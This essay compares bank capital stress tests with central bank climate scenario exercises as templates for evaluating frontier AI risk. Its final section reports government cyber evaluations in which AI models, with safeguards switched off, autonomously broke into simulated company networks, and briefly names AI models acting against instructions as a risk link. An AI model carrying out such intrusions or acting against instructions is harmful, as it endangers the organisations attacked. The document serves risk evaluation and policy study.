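# Central bank climate scenario exercises as a model for evaluating frontier AI risk

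## How capital stress tests differ from exploratory scenario exercises

A central bank climate scenario exercise is a study of what banks, and sometimes insurers, would lose in a few hypothetical climate futures. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve each ran such exercises between 2021 and 2024. The results did not directly affect how much capital any firm had to hold, unlike those of the better-known capital stress tests. Regulators have used capital stress tests since the 2008 financial crisis to check whether large banks could survive a severe recession.

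Writing for Microsoft in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the legal scholar Kathryn Judge described capital stress tests as a possible source of lessons for testing artificial intelligence. The climate exercises are a less obvious precedent but may be a better one, depending on what a capital stress test needs in order to work.

### From a recession to a capital requirement

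Capital is the shareholders' money that funds a bank, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other creditors. Supervisors measure it against risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe government bond counts for little or nothing and a business loan counts for much more. A hypothetical bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12%.

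A capital stress test begins with a scenario, which is an internally consistent description of a possible future. It is not a forecast and need not have a probability. Capital tests usually use a deep recession. In the scenario for the June 2026 test by the Federal Reserve (2026), unemployment rose by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fell 30%, commercial property prices fell 39% and share prices fell 58%.

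Economic models then estimate how many households and businesses would stop repaying their loans in the scenario, and how much the bank would still earn. Suppose the invented bank loses $9 billion on loans and trading but earns $4 billion before those losses. Its capital falls by $5 billion, which lowers its capital ratio by 5 percentage points to 7%, ignoring tax and assuming that risk-weighted assets do not change. The minimum is 4.5%, so the bank passes with $2.5 billion to spare. A weaker bank of the same size that started at 8%, with the same losses and earnings, would end at 3% and need another $1.5 billion to reach the minimum. According to Judge, such a bank usually forgoes dividends and share buybacks until it has built up the capital.

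In the United States, the projected loss also helps set a bank's ongoing capital requirement. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists three components of that requirement: the 4.5% minimum, a "stress capital buffer" of at least 2.5%, and a surcharge of at least 1% for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr explained in a 2025 speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, that the buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends. If the invented bank plans dividends worth half a percentage point, its buffer is 5.5% and its total requirement is 10%, below the 12% it holds. In June 2026, many banks had the minimum buffer of 2.5%, while DB USA Corporation, part of Deutsche Bank, had a buffer of 11.5%.

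British practice is looser. In its approach to stress testing from 2025 onwards, the Bank of England calls the pass mark a "hurdle rate" and treats the results as one input to its decisions on buffers, rather than using them to set buffers mechanically. It also reports that, as of 2024, no participating bank had needed to submit a plan to raise capital because of a stress test since 2016.

### Why investors believed the 2009 test

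The first US capital stress test took place during the financial crisis. Investors did not know how much large banks stood to lose on mortgages, and many banks could not credibly tell them. Between February and April 2009, US regulators examined the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of US banking assets. The Federal Reserve's design paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), set out two scenarios. The baseline followed the average of professional forecasts. The "more adverse" scenario had unemployment averaging 10.3% in 2010, against 8.8% in the baseline, and house prices falling 22% in 2009 and another 7% in 2010.

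The banks estimated their own losses over two years, and more than 150 supervisors, analysts and economists checked the figures against independent benchmarks. Regulators gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan as a guide, such as 18–20% over two years for credit cards in the adverse scenario. They based the ranges partly on the past losses of large banks and partly on models that relate loan performance to the economy.

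Estimated losses across the 19 banks came to about $600 billion. The Federal Reserve's overview of results, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), put the losses on loans at 9.1%, worse than in the peak loss years of the 1930s. To pass, a bank had to finish 2010 with common equity, the most loss-absorbing kind of capital, above 4% of risk-weighted assets, and with a broader measure of capital above 6%. Ten banks fell short. Their combined shortfall was $185 billion measured at the end of 2008, but asset sales, restructured capital and better earnings had cut it to $75 billion by the time the results came out in May. Geithner, Bernanke and colleagues (2009) announced in *The Treasury Capital Assistance Program and the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that the ten banks had until June 8 to draw up a plan and until November 9 to carry it out.

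These numbers were believable for two reasons. First, the recession had already begun, so regulators could build the adverse scenario from hardships that were already visible. The economy worsened while the test was running, and by late April forecasters expected unemployment of 9.3% in 2010, approaching the adverse figure. Second, Congress had already voted $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise enough from investors. This backing allowed regulators to be strict. Judge regards it as critical, because regulators hesitate to publish bad news about a bank unless they can contain the consequences.

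Nine of the ten banks found private funding by the deadline, and bank shares recovered after the results came out. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, calls the test remarkably successful. But he was a participant, and he also lists other support that was in place, including government guarantees of bank funding and lending by the Federal Reserve. It is hard to say how much of the recovery in confidence was due to the test alone.

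### Taking away the pass mark

In an exploratory scenario exercise, firms estimate the effects of hypothetical futures so that they and the supervisor can learn from the results, and there is no pass mark. European authorities often call their climate exercises "stress tests" too. *Feeling Stressed?* (Pantos, 2025), a study of British practice, treats stress testing as a special case of scenario analysis, which began as a tool for strategic planning. Comparing the 2026 US test with the climate exercise in the Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) shows most clearly how capital stress tests and exploratory exercises differ.

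| | US capital stress test, 2026 | Bank of England climate exercise, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check that each bank has enough capital for a severe recession | Size exposures and improve firms' and the Bank's ability to model them |
| Horizon | About two years | 30 years |
| Who estimates | Mostly the Federal Reserve, with banks' data | The banks and insurers |
| Consequence | Normally sets each bank's buffer | No effect on capital requirements; may inform supervision and policy |
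| Publication | Bank by bank | Results for the system as a whole |

The row on who does the estimating is the least reliable for telling the two types of exercise apart. British capital tests combine the banks' estimates with the Bank of England's own. Climate exercises also vary. Resources for the Future's *Climate Scenario Analysis 101* cites a survey in which regulators did the modelling in more than half of the exercises, and firms did it alone in about a fifth. Firms know their customers better than regulators do, but each firm uses its own models and data, so their estimates are hard to compare.

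The difference in time horizon matters more, because the heaviest physical damage from climate change lies decades away and a two-year scenario would miss most of it. Yet over 30 years errors compound, and a bank would stop lending to some customers and find others. The Bank of England handled this by asking firms to apply the scenarios to their balance sheets as they stood at the end of 2020, and then to describe separately how they would respond.

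The main difference is that the results of capital stress tests affect how much capital banks must hold, while those of exploratory exercises do not. This has benefits, but it also gives banks a reason to prepare for the test instead of the danger. Barr describes how, in the late 2010s, some banks bought cheap financial contracts that would pay out in a recession much like the one in the Federal Reserve's scenario. These hedges cut projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks, but they offered little real protection because they would have become prohibitively expensive to maintain once a downturn began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Barr proposes separating the tests from capital requirements altogether and raising the fixed requirements to compensate, which would leave supervisors free to vary the scenarios and models.

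The Federal Reserve left capital buffers unchanged in 2026 while it took comments on its models, so that year's stress test results did not affect them. In September 2026, its board voted 6–1 to invite comment on scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Test results will therefore still affect capital requirements, but averaging will make the requirements vary less from year to year.

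### Known odds and deep uncertainty

The probability of a recession of a given depth can be roughly estimated. In 2009 the Federal Reserve used the track record of one survey of forecasters since the late 1970s to estimate a roughly 10% chance that unemployment would reach the level in the adverse scenario. Forecasters' own stated probabilities implied about a 15% chance of both growth as weak and unemployment as high as in that scenario. These estimates were imprecise, and by April events were already making them out of date. But anyone who doubted them could recalculate them from the same records.

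Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, traces the term to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book on long-term policy by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003). It also quotes an earlier policy analyst, Edward Quade, who thought uncertainties with known distributions were "among the least of our worries" compared with ignorance about the state of the world and human behaviour.

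Bank losses from climate change over 30 years fit the description fairly well. Experts disagree about how much a degree of warming reduces economic output. They have no agreed probability that governments will suddenly raise carbon prices in 2031, as one of the Bank of England's scenarios assumes. People also disagree about how much weight to give a loss in 2050 against a cost today. But the uncertainty is deeper for policy than for temperature. For its hottest scenario, which assumes that governments adopt no new climate policies, the Bank of England used the 90th percentile of projected warming. Climate scientists could supply a distribution for temperature under a given policy, but there was no comparable distribution for the policy itself. The Bank also left conflict and mass migration out of the calibration because they were too hard to model.

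Lempert and colleagues respond to deep uncertainty by examining a vast range of plausible futures instead of searching for a best prediction. They look for near-term strategies that hold up across those futures, often ones that can adapt as events unfold. An exercise with three scenarios is a very limited version of this approach, but it also examines what would happen in each future without first settling how likely each one is.

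### The case for the climate comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability evaluation is a test of what such a model can do, for example whether it can break into a simulated computer network. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold resembles a bank's pass mark turned upside down, since here it is the high score that triggers action. An evaluation also measures ability and not harm. How much damage a capable model does depends on who uses it, what safeguards surround it and how well its targets defend themselves. (The Bank of England names "the adoption of artificial intelligence" as a possible subject for a future exploratory exercise, but that would concern the resilience of the financial system, which is a different matter from evaluating the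 models.)

The argument for treating climate exercises as the closer precedent starts from what a capital stress test requires:

1. **Evidence that links shocks to losses.** In 2009 regulators could draw on the past loan losses of large banks.
2. **A credible scenario.** The recession was under way, and professional forecasts gave a common starting point.
3. **A common unit for loss and buffer, with a pass mark.** Losses and capital are both sums of money, so one subtracts from the other and the remainder either clears the minimum or does not.
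4. **A remedy for failure.** A bank that falls short can raise capital or hold back dividends, and in 2009 the Treasury stood ready to supply the rest.

Frontier AI risk, the argument continues, lacks some of these: a long record connecting a model's evaluation results to the harm that followed its release, an agreed scenario of how serious harm would happen, and a common unit for measuring dangerous abilities and the safeguards that offset them. A developer may accept that its model has crossed a threshold and still not know which safeguard would be enough. Central banks faced similar gaps with climate change, and they built an exercise that could go ahead without a pass mark. On this reasoning, anyone designing an evaluation regime for frontier AI should study the climate exercises before the capital tests.

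The argument would fail if AI harms could be measured well enough to set a meaningful pass mark, or if nobody could write scenarios that developers and governments were willing to share. It would also have little practical value if exercises without a pass mark changed nothing.

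## What the three climate exercises asked and found

The Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Federal Reserve ran their climate exercises with little past evidence linking climate shocks to bank losses. Some of their scenarios dealt with physical risk, which is financial loss from effects of climate change such as floods, storms and heat. Others dealt with transition risk, which is financial loss from the move to a low-carbon economy, for example through a sudden rise in carbon prices. For transition risk, all three started from shared scenarios published by the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors.

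### The Bank of England, 2021–22

The Bank of England launched its exercise in June 2021 with seven banks and building societies, which did about 70% of UK bank lending to households and businesses. Eleven insurers also took part, counting the Lloyd's of London market as one. They worked through three 30-year scenarios, which differ mainly in the carbon price, a cost per tonne of emissions that stands in for climate policy as a whole:

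- **Early Action.** The carbon price rises gradually from about $30 at the end of 2020 to just under $900 in 2050.
- **Late Action.** The price stays at $30 until 2030 and then climbs steeply to over $1,000. The shock causes a short recession, and UK unemployment reaches 8.5%.
- **No Additional Action.** Governments adopt no new policies, and warming reaches 3.3°C by 2050. Climate scientists would expect that much warming only later in the century. The Bank moved damage from 2050–2080 forward so that it fell within the 30 years.

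Banks projected their heaviest losses in the Late Action scenario. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) put the extra loan losses at about £110 billion over the period, more than doubling the loss rate banks would expect without climate risks. About 40% of the losses came in the first five years of the transition, which matters because a bank can absorb a steady loss out of its profits more easily than a sudden one. Across firms and scenarios, the losses were equivalent to an average reduction of 10–15% in annual profits.

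In No Additional Action, where warming goes unchecked, banks' loss rates rose by just over 50%, less than in Late Action. That ranking is unreliable because banks were poor at modelling what floods and storms would do to their corporate customers. When the Bank's staff corrected for some of the gaps, corporate loss rates rose by 40%, bringing total losses to around the Late Action level. The exercise also stops in 2050, before the worst damage in this scenario.

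No Additional Action was the worst of the three scenarios for insurers. Their investments lost 15% of their value, compared with 11% in Late Action and 8% in Early Action. General insurers, which cover property and liability, expected average annual losses on UK policies to rise by about 50% by the end of the scenario. Bank staff reran the figures with more conservative assumptions and found the increase could be up to four times what firms had submitted. Many insurers had bought their models from outside vendors and could not adjust them to match the flooding and storms in the scenario.

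In a Bank of England news release (2022), deputy governor Sam Woods said that firms could probably absorb these costs "without material risks to solvency". That is a reasonable reading of the submissions, but the exercise was not designed to establish it. It left out banks' trading losses and did not project risk-weighted assets in detail, so it could not show where capital ratios would end up. Customers could also lose out even if firms stayed solvent. About 90% of the £200 billion that life insurers lost on investments in the No Additional Action scenario would fall on policyholders or be offset elsewhere on the balance sheet. Insurers also expected that around 7% of the UK households they covered could end up without insurance.

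When a company borrowed from more than one participating bank, the highest estimate of its loss rate was on average around ten times the lowest. To see how much this mattered, the Bank's staff recalculated the Early Action losses on these companies, applying the lowest loss rate that any bank had projected for each company to all its lenders. The total fell to 0.21 times the submitted figure, and it rose to 2.31 times that figure when they used the highest rates instead.

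Some of this gap reflects differences between loans, since one bank may hold better collateral than another. But banks also disagreed about whether a customer would manage to carry out its plan to cut emissions. Most of the disagreement disappeared in the totals for whole corporate portfolios, where the highest loss rate was only about twice the lowest, presumably because a bank that was pessimistic about one borrower was optimistic about another.

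### The European Central Bank, 2022

The ECB used its 2022 annual stress test to study climate risk. According to the ECB's *Banks must sharpen their focus on climate risk* (2022), 104 banks took part. The first of the test's three modules was a questionnaire about how banks tested themselves for climate risk. The second measured how much they earned from 22 high-emission industries and how much their largest customers in those industries emitted. In the third, 41 of the more advanced banks projected losses.

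Those 41 banks faced three short scenarios. The first compressed a steep rise in the carbon price into 2022–24. The second was a year of severe drought and heat. In the third, floods hit across Europe on 1 January 2022 and cut home prices by 45% in the areas at highest risk. The banks also projected loan losses along three 30-year paths much like the British ones.

The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) put the combined losses in the short scenarios at around €70 billion. This adds a three-year policy shock to two one-year disasters, so it is not the loss in any single imagined future. The ECB considered it a significant understatement of the risk, for four reasons:

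1. The scenarios had no economic downturn to accompany the climate shocks. The economy kept growing even as carbon prices soared.
2. The banks' data and models captured climate effects only crudely.
3. Supervisors did not adjust the banks' projections, as they would in a regular stress test.
4. The exercise covered only about a third of the 41 banks' total exposures.

However, most banks left insurance and public disaster relief out of their drought and heat projections, which probably made those losses too high. The ECB is still likely to be right that the total is too low, but its four reasons are not enough to calculate a corrected figure. Tripling the €70 billion to cover the missing exposures, for instance, would assume that those exposures are as vulnerable as the ones in the exercise.

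The questionnaire gave clearer results. Around 60% of banks had no well-integrated framework for climate stress testing. Of those that had one, only 19% used it when deciding whether to grant loans.

The projections also showed that the scenarios barely affected the output of many credit models. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability that the borrower defaults, multiplied by the share of the debt the bank would then lose and by the amount owed. With a 2% probability of default and a 40% loss on default, the expected loss on a €1 million loan is €8,000, and a climate scenario that changes neither percentage leaves it at €8,000. When the ECB compared an orderly transition with a disorderly one, some industries suffered far more than others, but the projected default probabilities hardly differed except in mining. The share lost on default also did not respond properly to the extra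 physical damage in the hottest scenario.

About 10% of the banks that supplied projections used no climate factors. Others often used only the carbon price. The ECB therefore advised readers to treat the 30-year losses as a "qualitative yardstick" for the direction of losses.

### The Federal Reserve, 2023

The Federal Reserve ran a pilot with six of the largest US banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. It did not publish a total for losses. The main figures in its *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) are changes in the average probability of default, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

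For physical risk, the banks estimated how a severe Northeast hurricane in the climate of 2050 would affect their home and commercial property loans within a year. In the harshest versions, the damage was a "200-year" loss, meaning a loss at least that large has a 0.5% chance of occurring in any given year. Banks ran this case once with existing insurance and once with none. Each bank then repeated the analysis for a disaster and region that mattered more to its own business, choosing hurricanes, floods or wildfires in the Southeast or Southwest. For transition risk, the banks compared two NGFS paths over 2023–32, one with current policies and one that reaches net zero emissions by 2050.

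| Change in average probability of default (basis points) | Commercial property | Homes | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast hurricane, 200-year loss, no insurance | +40 | +10 | not covered |
| Disaster of the bank's choice, 200-year loss, no insurance | +260 | +110 | not covered |
| Net zero path compared with current policies | +100 | not covered | +30 |

The effects of physical risk were concentrated in a minority of loans, which the averages don't show. In the uninsured Northeast hurricane, the default probability changed for only about a fifth of the commercial property loans in the region, and it rose by more than 500 basis points for 1.4% of them. In the disasters that banks chose, 9.2% of loans had a rise that large. The averages also count every loan equally, whatever its size, so nobody can convert them into dollars lost. Each bank also chose its own path, wind speed and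 storm surge for the Northeast hurricane. Some picked from thousands of simulated storms, while others redirected historical hurricanes over places where they had many loans.

The effect of the net zero path looks small for such a large increase in the carbon price because of what goes into a credit model. Default probabilities depend heavily on the state of the economy, including unemployment, output and property prices, and the NGFS paths kept these benign. The carbon price has a separate effect only if the bank estimates how it would change each borrower's costs and revenue, and several banks assumed that some industries would not be affected at all. Most of the banks regarded both paths as orderly and saw little difference between them over ten years. The banks also started from the end of 2022, when their loans were in good health. The results are therefore weak evidence about a transition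 that triggers a recession or begins during one.

Most banks fed the climate scenarios into credit models they already had. Suppose a home worth $400,000 has a $240,000 mortgage, so the loan is 60% of the home's value. If a storm does $100,000 of uninsured damage, the value drops to $300,000 and the ratio rises to 80%. The model then assigns the default probability that past experience suggests for a ratio of 80%. But many past borrowers reached that ratio because they made a small down payment or because local prices fell. A family that has to rebuild its house may behave differently, especially if its neighbours and employer also have to rebuild. Some banks acknowledged that their models assume past relationships will hold as the climate and the economy change. The harshest scenario describes widespread damage without insurance or government help, and these banks noted that historical data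 contain no relevant examples of this.

### The static balance sheet problem

| | Bank of England | ECB | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 banks and building societies, 11 insurers | 104 banks, 41 of which projected losses | 6 banks |
| Horizon | 30 years | 1, 3 and 30 years | 1 and 10 years |
| Scenarios | Early, late and no additional climate policy | Carbon price shock, drought and heat, flood; three long policy paths | Northeast hurricane, disaster of the bank's choice; current policies and net zero |
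| Balance sheet | Static, as at end-2020 | Static in the short scenarios, free to change over 30 years | Static, as at end-2022 |
| Consequence | Did not set capital requirements; informed supervision | No direct effect on capital; informed supervision | None for capital or supervision |

A static balance sheet assumes that a bank's loans and investments stay the same throughout the scenario. This makes results easier to interpret, because the losses come from the scenario and not from the bank's guesses about its own future decisions. The assumption does little harm over one year but is unrealistic over 30, especially for general insurers, which can reset their prices every year. The Bank of England thought the assumption probably increased losses overall.

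For consumer credit, though, it pushed later losses down. Suppose a bank has 100 credit card customers, of whom 20 have a 10% chance of defaulting each year and 80 have a 1% chance. It expects 2.8% of them to default in the first year. If it never replaces those who default, about 7 risky customers and 72 safe ones remain after ten years, and the expected default rate is 1.8%. The rate falls only because so many of the risky customers have dropped out of the calculation, whereas a real bank would have taken on new ones.

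In its 30-year paths, the ECB instead let banks change their lending. Banks planned to lend less to the most polluting industries, especially in the path with no new climate policy, where their lending to electricity and energy companies was about half what it was in the orderly path. These plans reduced the projected losses, but they depend on banks being able to leave an industry when they want to.

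The Bank of England tested that assumption in a second round in February 2022, when it asked firms to suppose their competitors were making similar moves. Banks then recognised that they might be unable to withdraw credit from smaller borrowers without making those borrowers insolvent, so a plan that protects one bank may not work if all of them follow it.

### Why the disagreements were firmer than the totals

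Each loss total depends heavily on how the central bank set up its exercise. The British figure of £110 billion was calculated with a recession, and the ECB's €70 billion without one. Both central banks warned that their estimates were very uncertain. Both exercises found that banks lose less from early climate policy than from late policy, but these findings are not fully independent, because both exercises built on NGFS scenarios in which late policy is more abrupt and does more economic damage.

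The disagreement between banks is a different kind of result because it describes the banks themselves and holds whichever future arrives. The Federal Reserve compared how much the six banks in its exercise expected the net zero path to raise the probability of default for companies that borrowed from more than one of them. For more than 20% of the loans to these companies, the estimates differed by over 100 basis points, and for almost 6% they differed by over 500. The ECB found that European banks disagreed even about present-day facts, reporting different emissions for the same companies because they used different data vendors or estimation methods.

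The significance of this spread can be overstated, because the Bank of England deliberately let firms choose their own methods. A compulsory method would have brought the estimates closer together without necessarily making them more accurate. When the Bank's staff applied a single method to life insurers' investments, the range narrowed, but the analysis also suggested that losses in Late Action and No Additional Action could be around 50% higher than the insurers had submitted.

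All three exercises found specific gaps in banks' data. British banks often did not know where their corporate customers' buildings and factories were. Euro area banks could not assign an energy rating to 13% of the property securing their loans, and 65% of the banks used estimates for at least some of the ratings they reported. US banks lacked consistent records of how much insurance borrowers had, although insurance was one of the main things the hurricane scenarios varied.

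These weaknesses would have made any pass mark unreliable. British general insurers that managed to adapt their models to the scenario typically reported much higher losses than those that did not, so a test that failed firms for large losses would have penalised the insurers that had done the work best.

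## Whether shared scenarios can describe AI risk

In the climate exercises, banks' disagreements about the same borrower were meaningful only because the banks had started from the same scenarios. A chain of models produces those scenarios. Two of the conditions for a capital stress test, a credible scenario and evidence that connects shocks to losses, depend on how good the links in that chain are.

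### From a climate policy to a bank loss

The NGFS publishes its long-term scenarios in numbered sets. The fifth came out in November 2024 and contains seven scenarios. *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes the modelling behind the fifth set. This modelling covers the first five links below, and banks add the sixth.

1. **Policy.** Each scenario starts with a story about governments. In "Current Policies" they keep only the measures they had in place by March 2024. In "Delayed Transition" they do the same until 2030 and then act hard enough to keep warming below 2°C.
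2. **Emissions.** Three separate models work out how energy and land use would change under the policy, mostly by favouring the cheapest technologies. They also produce the carbon price, which is the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to reach the target and does not predict any market price.
3. **Temperature.** A climate model called MAGICC converts the emissions into global warming.
4. **Damage.** A damage function, which is a formula that turns a change in climate into a loss of economic output, supplies the cost of the warming.
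5. **Output.** A model of the world economy, NiGEM, works out what the damage and the carbon price do to each country's output, inflation and interest rates.
6. **Default and loss.** Banks feed the economic figures into their credit models.

The NGFS uses three models for the second link because they rest on different assumptions. In one model, building a coal plant with carbon capture in 2050 costs $2,012–2,836 per kilowatt, depending on the region, while in another it costs about $4,131. A single decision by the modellers can also matter a great deal elsewhere in the chain. In Delayed Transition, they add one percentage point to the premium on investment in 2031 and 2032 to represent a loss of business confidence. In the orderly scenarios, governments invest half of the carbon tax revenue, while in the others they return the revenue through tax cuts. These choices are reasonable, but they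 help determine how costly late policy looks, and there has been no sudden global climate policy to check them against.

The ECB's 30-year paths show how such choices affect the results. Output grows by 65% by 2050 in the orderly path and by 57% in the hot path, where governments adopt no new climate policy. The hot economy is by then about 95% as large as the orderly one (1.57/1.65). Average annual growth is roughly 1.5% in the hot path, compared with 1.7% in the orderly path. Borrowers become much richer in both, which is probably one reason the banks' long-run projections differed so little.

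### The retracted damage function

The damage function is the most disputed link. Until 2024 the NGFS used one that responded only to average temperature. In its fifth set of scenarios, the NGFS (2024) replaced it with a function from a *Nature* study by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). The new function also included temperature variability, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain. The projected loss of world output in 2050 rose from 2% to 7% in the net zero scenario and from 5% to 15% under current policies, relative to a hypothetical world with no climate damage and no transition. The NGFS also moved from adverse to median assumptions about warming and damage, which would have lowered the estimates, so the new function alone probably raised projected losses by more than these net increases.

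Most of the increase arose because the new function also counted a climate shock's effects on growth for up to ten years afterwards, whereas the old one counted only the immediate effect. Suppose a hot year lowers a region's growth by 0.2 percentage points. If the same drag continues for ten more years, output ends up about 2.2% lower. If the drag halves every year instead, output ends up about 0.4% lower. It is unclear from historical data how long the effects last, and Ju and colleagues call the question unresolved.

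In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang had found errors in the 1995–1999 economic data for Uzbekistan, a small economy that had a disproportionate influence on the global results. Both critiques argued that the study understated its uncertainty because it treated regions as more independent of each other than they are. According to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), fixing these problems changed the projected mid-century loss from 19% to 17%. This figure weights regions by population, so it is not comparable with the NGFS totals. The study's authors retracted it on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Retraction Watch, the changes were "too substantial for a correction".

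The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the general finding. The institute made its own estimates from different data and got losses of the same order of magnitude. It also describes a further critique, published by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, in which Hopper argued that the study exaggerated damage by adding up the delayed effects without letting them fade. That objection is harder to deal with than the Uzbek error because it concerns the form of the function, which correcting the data does not change.

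On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account and pointed out that results without the disputed damage estimates remained valid. It promised a new independent scientific advisory committee and an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. It had not listed a replacement among its publications by 23 October 2026.

The retraction does not affect the results of the three exercises, which all finished before the fifth set of scenarios appeared. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* traces the British and European exercises to the second set. But the retraction does show a drawback of sharing scenarios, since one faulty spreadsheet can reach every user at once. Sharing also made the fault easier to find and contain. Outsiders could check the study because its data were public, and the NGFS could tell users exactly which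 outputs to distrust.

### What the climate scenarios leave out

The NGFS acknowledges that its scenarios omit tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly. They also omit migration and "polycrises", in which several crises worsen one another. Damage functions are based on past weather and output, so they cannot capture extremes that nobody has yet experienced. The separate estimates for tropical cyclones cover damage from wind but not from heavy rain.

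Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* objects that even the higher damage estimates are subtracted from strong economic growth. All the scenarios share a growth path in which world output rises from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050. Taking 15% off the 2050 figure leaves about $239 trillion, still more than twice the output of 2015. Severe warming without a serious interruption to growth may be possible, but a bank that prepares only for that future is unprepared for one in which warming does seriously interrupt growth.

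The NGFS replies that its scenarios "are not forecasts" and only illustrate plausible pathways. This answers the objection that a scenario is unlikely, but it is less convincing against the objection that the set leaves out the worst outcomes, because users will naturally read the hottest scenario as a severe one. However, the scenarios also ignore long-term adaptation, such as better flood defences, which would reduce the losses.

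### A similar chain for AI

A chain for frontier AI could have four links: what a model can do, who can use it, how often people misuse it or it malfunctions, and how much harm follows. There is less evidence for each successive link.

| Link | What one would need to know | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which dangerous tasks the model can complete | Direct tests that evaluators can repeat on each new model |
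| Access | Who has the model, and with which safeguards | Partial: estimates of how far freely downloadable models lag behind |
| Misuse or malfunction | How often people attack with it, or it acts against instructions | Reports of incidents, which do not give a rate |
| Harm | How much damage each attack or failure does | Little that would carry over to a more capable model |

Cyberattacks are the best case for measuring the first link. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In one test, "The Last Ones", a model must complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so in April 2026. AISI also found that it succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

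AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. AI evaluators have an advantage over climate modellers on this link because they can repeat a test and count the outcomes, which climate modellers cannot do for the year 2050.

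But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra starting access. The test results are also consistent with a very wide range of harm. For example, 1,000 attempted attacks a year would cause an annual loss of $10 million if 1% succeeded and each success cost $1 million, but $50 billion if half succeeded and each cost $100 million. Better capability tests would narrow that range somewhat, but most of it comes from the later links.

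Evidence on access goes out of date quickly. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. It later found a shorter lag, but warned that this finding could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

On the last link, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) that the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Zero Energy has since come closer to a real network, but it measures a break-in and not the damage a company would suffer. No damage function exists for frontier AI, whereas climate economists have decades of data on weather and economic output from many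 countries with which to debate theirs.

### The Bank of England's AI scenarios

The Bank of England has started to write AI scenarios anyway, for a narrower purpose. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks. The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied in April that it was already using scenarios to explore how AI investment, development and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Breeden said the aim was to ensure that the Bank's wider stress tests covered a broad range of outcomes. The Bank was also working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI trading agents and learn when many of them might buy or sell together and make a market panic worse.

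These scenarios concern financial stability, so they should include a fall in AI companies' share prices even if no model ever does anything dangerous.

The Bank's work on cyberattacks is closer to the AI chain. In July its governor, Bailey (2026), told the committee that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had used three indicative scenarios to study the cyber risk from frontier AI. He said the balance between attackers and defenders depends on three uncertainties: how quickly firms get better at finding and fixing weaknesses, whether new abilities help attack more than defence, and how soon malicious actors get hold of the best models. These roughly match the chain's capability and access links, plus the state of the defences.

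In all three scenarios, frontier AI may greatly increase the number of software weaknesses that firms have to assess and repair, so a bank can prepare to patch software faster without knowing which scenario will come true. Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and, according to UK Finance, the banking trade body, had disclosed 1,596 of them. Bailey warned that hurried repairs could cause outages across connected systems even if nobody attacked.

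The work has since moved towards formal testing. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), the Bank was considering a broader AI stress test in October. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee judged that growing AI capabilities were making cyber and operational risks more prominent. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include frontier AI threats in its 2027 operational resilience test, which examines how financial firms would cope with a serious disruption.

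So regulators can write scenarios about at least one kind of AI risk and get firms to use them. These firms are possible victims rather than AI developers, so they can describe their own defences and recovery plans but not what the next model will be able to do or how well its safeguards will work. A shared scenario for frontier AI would need information from both groups.

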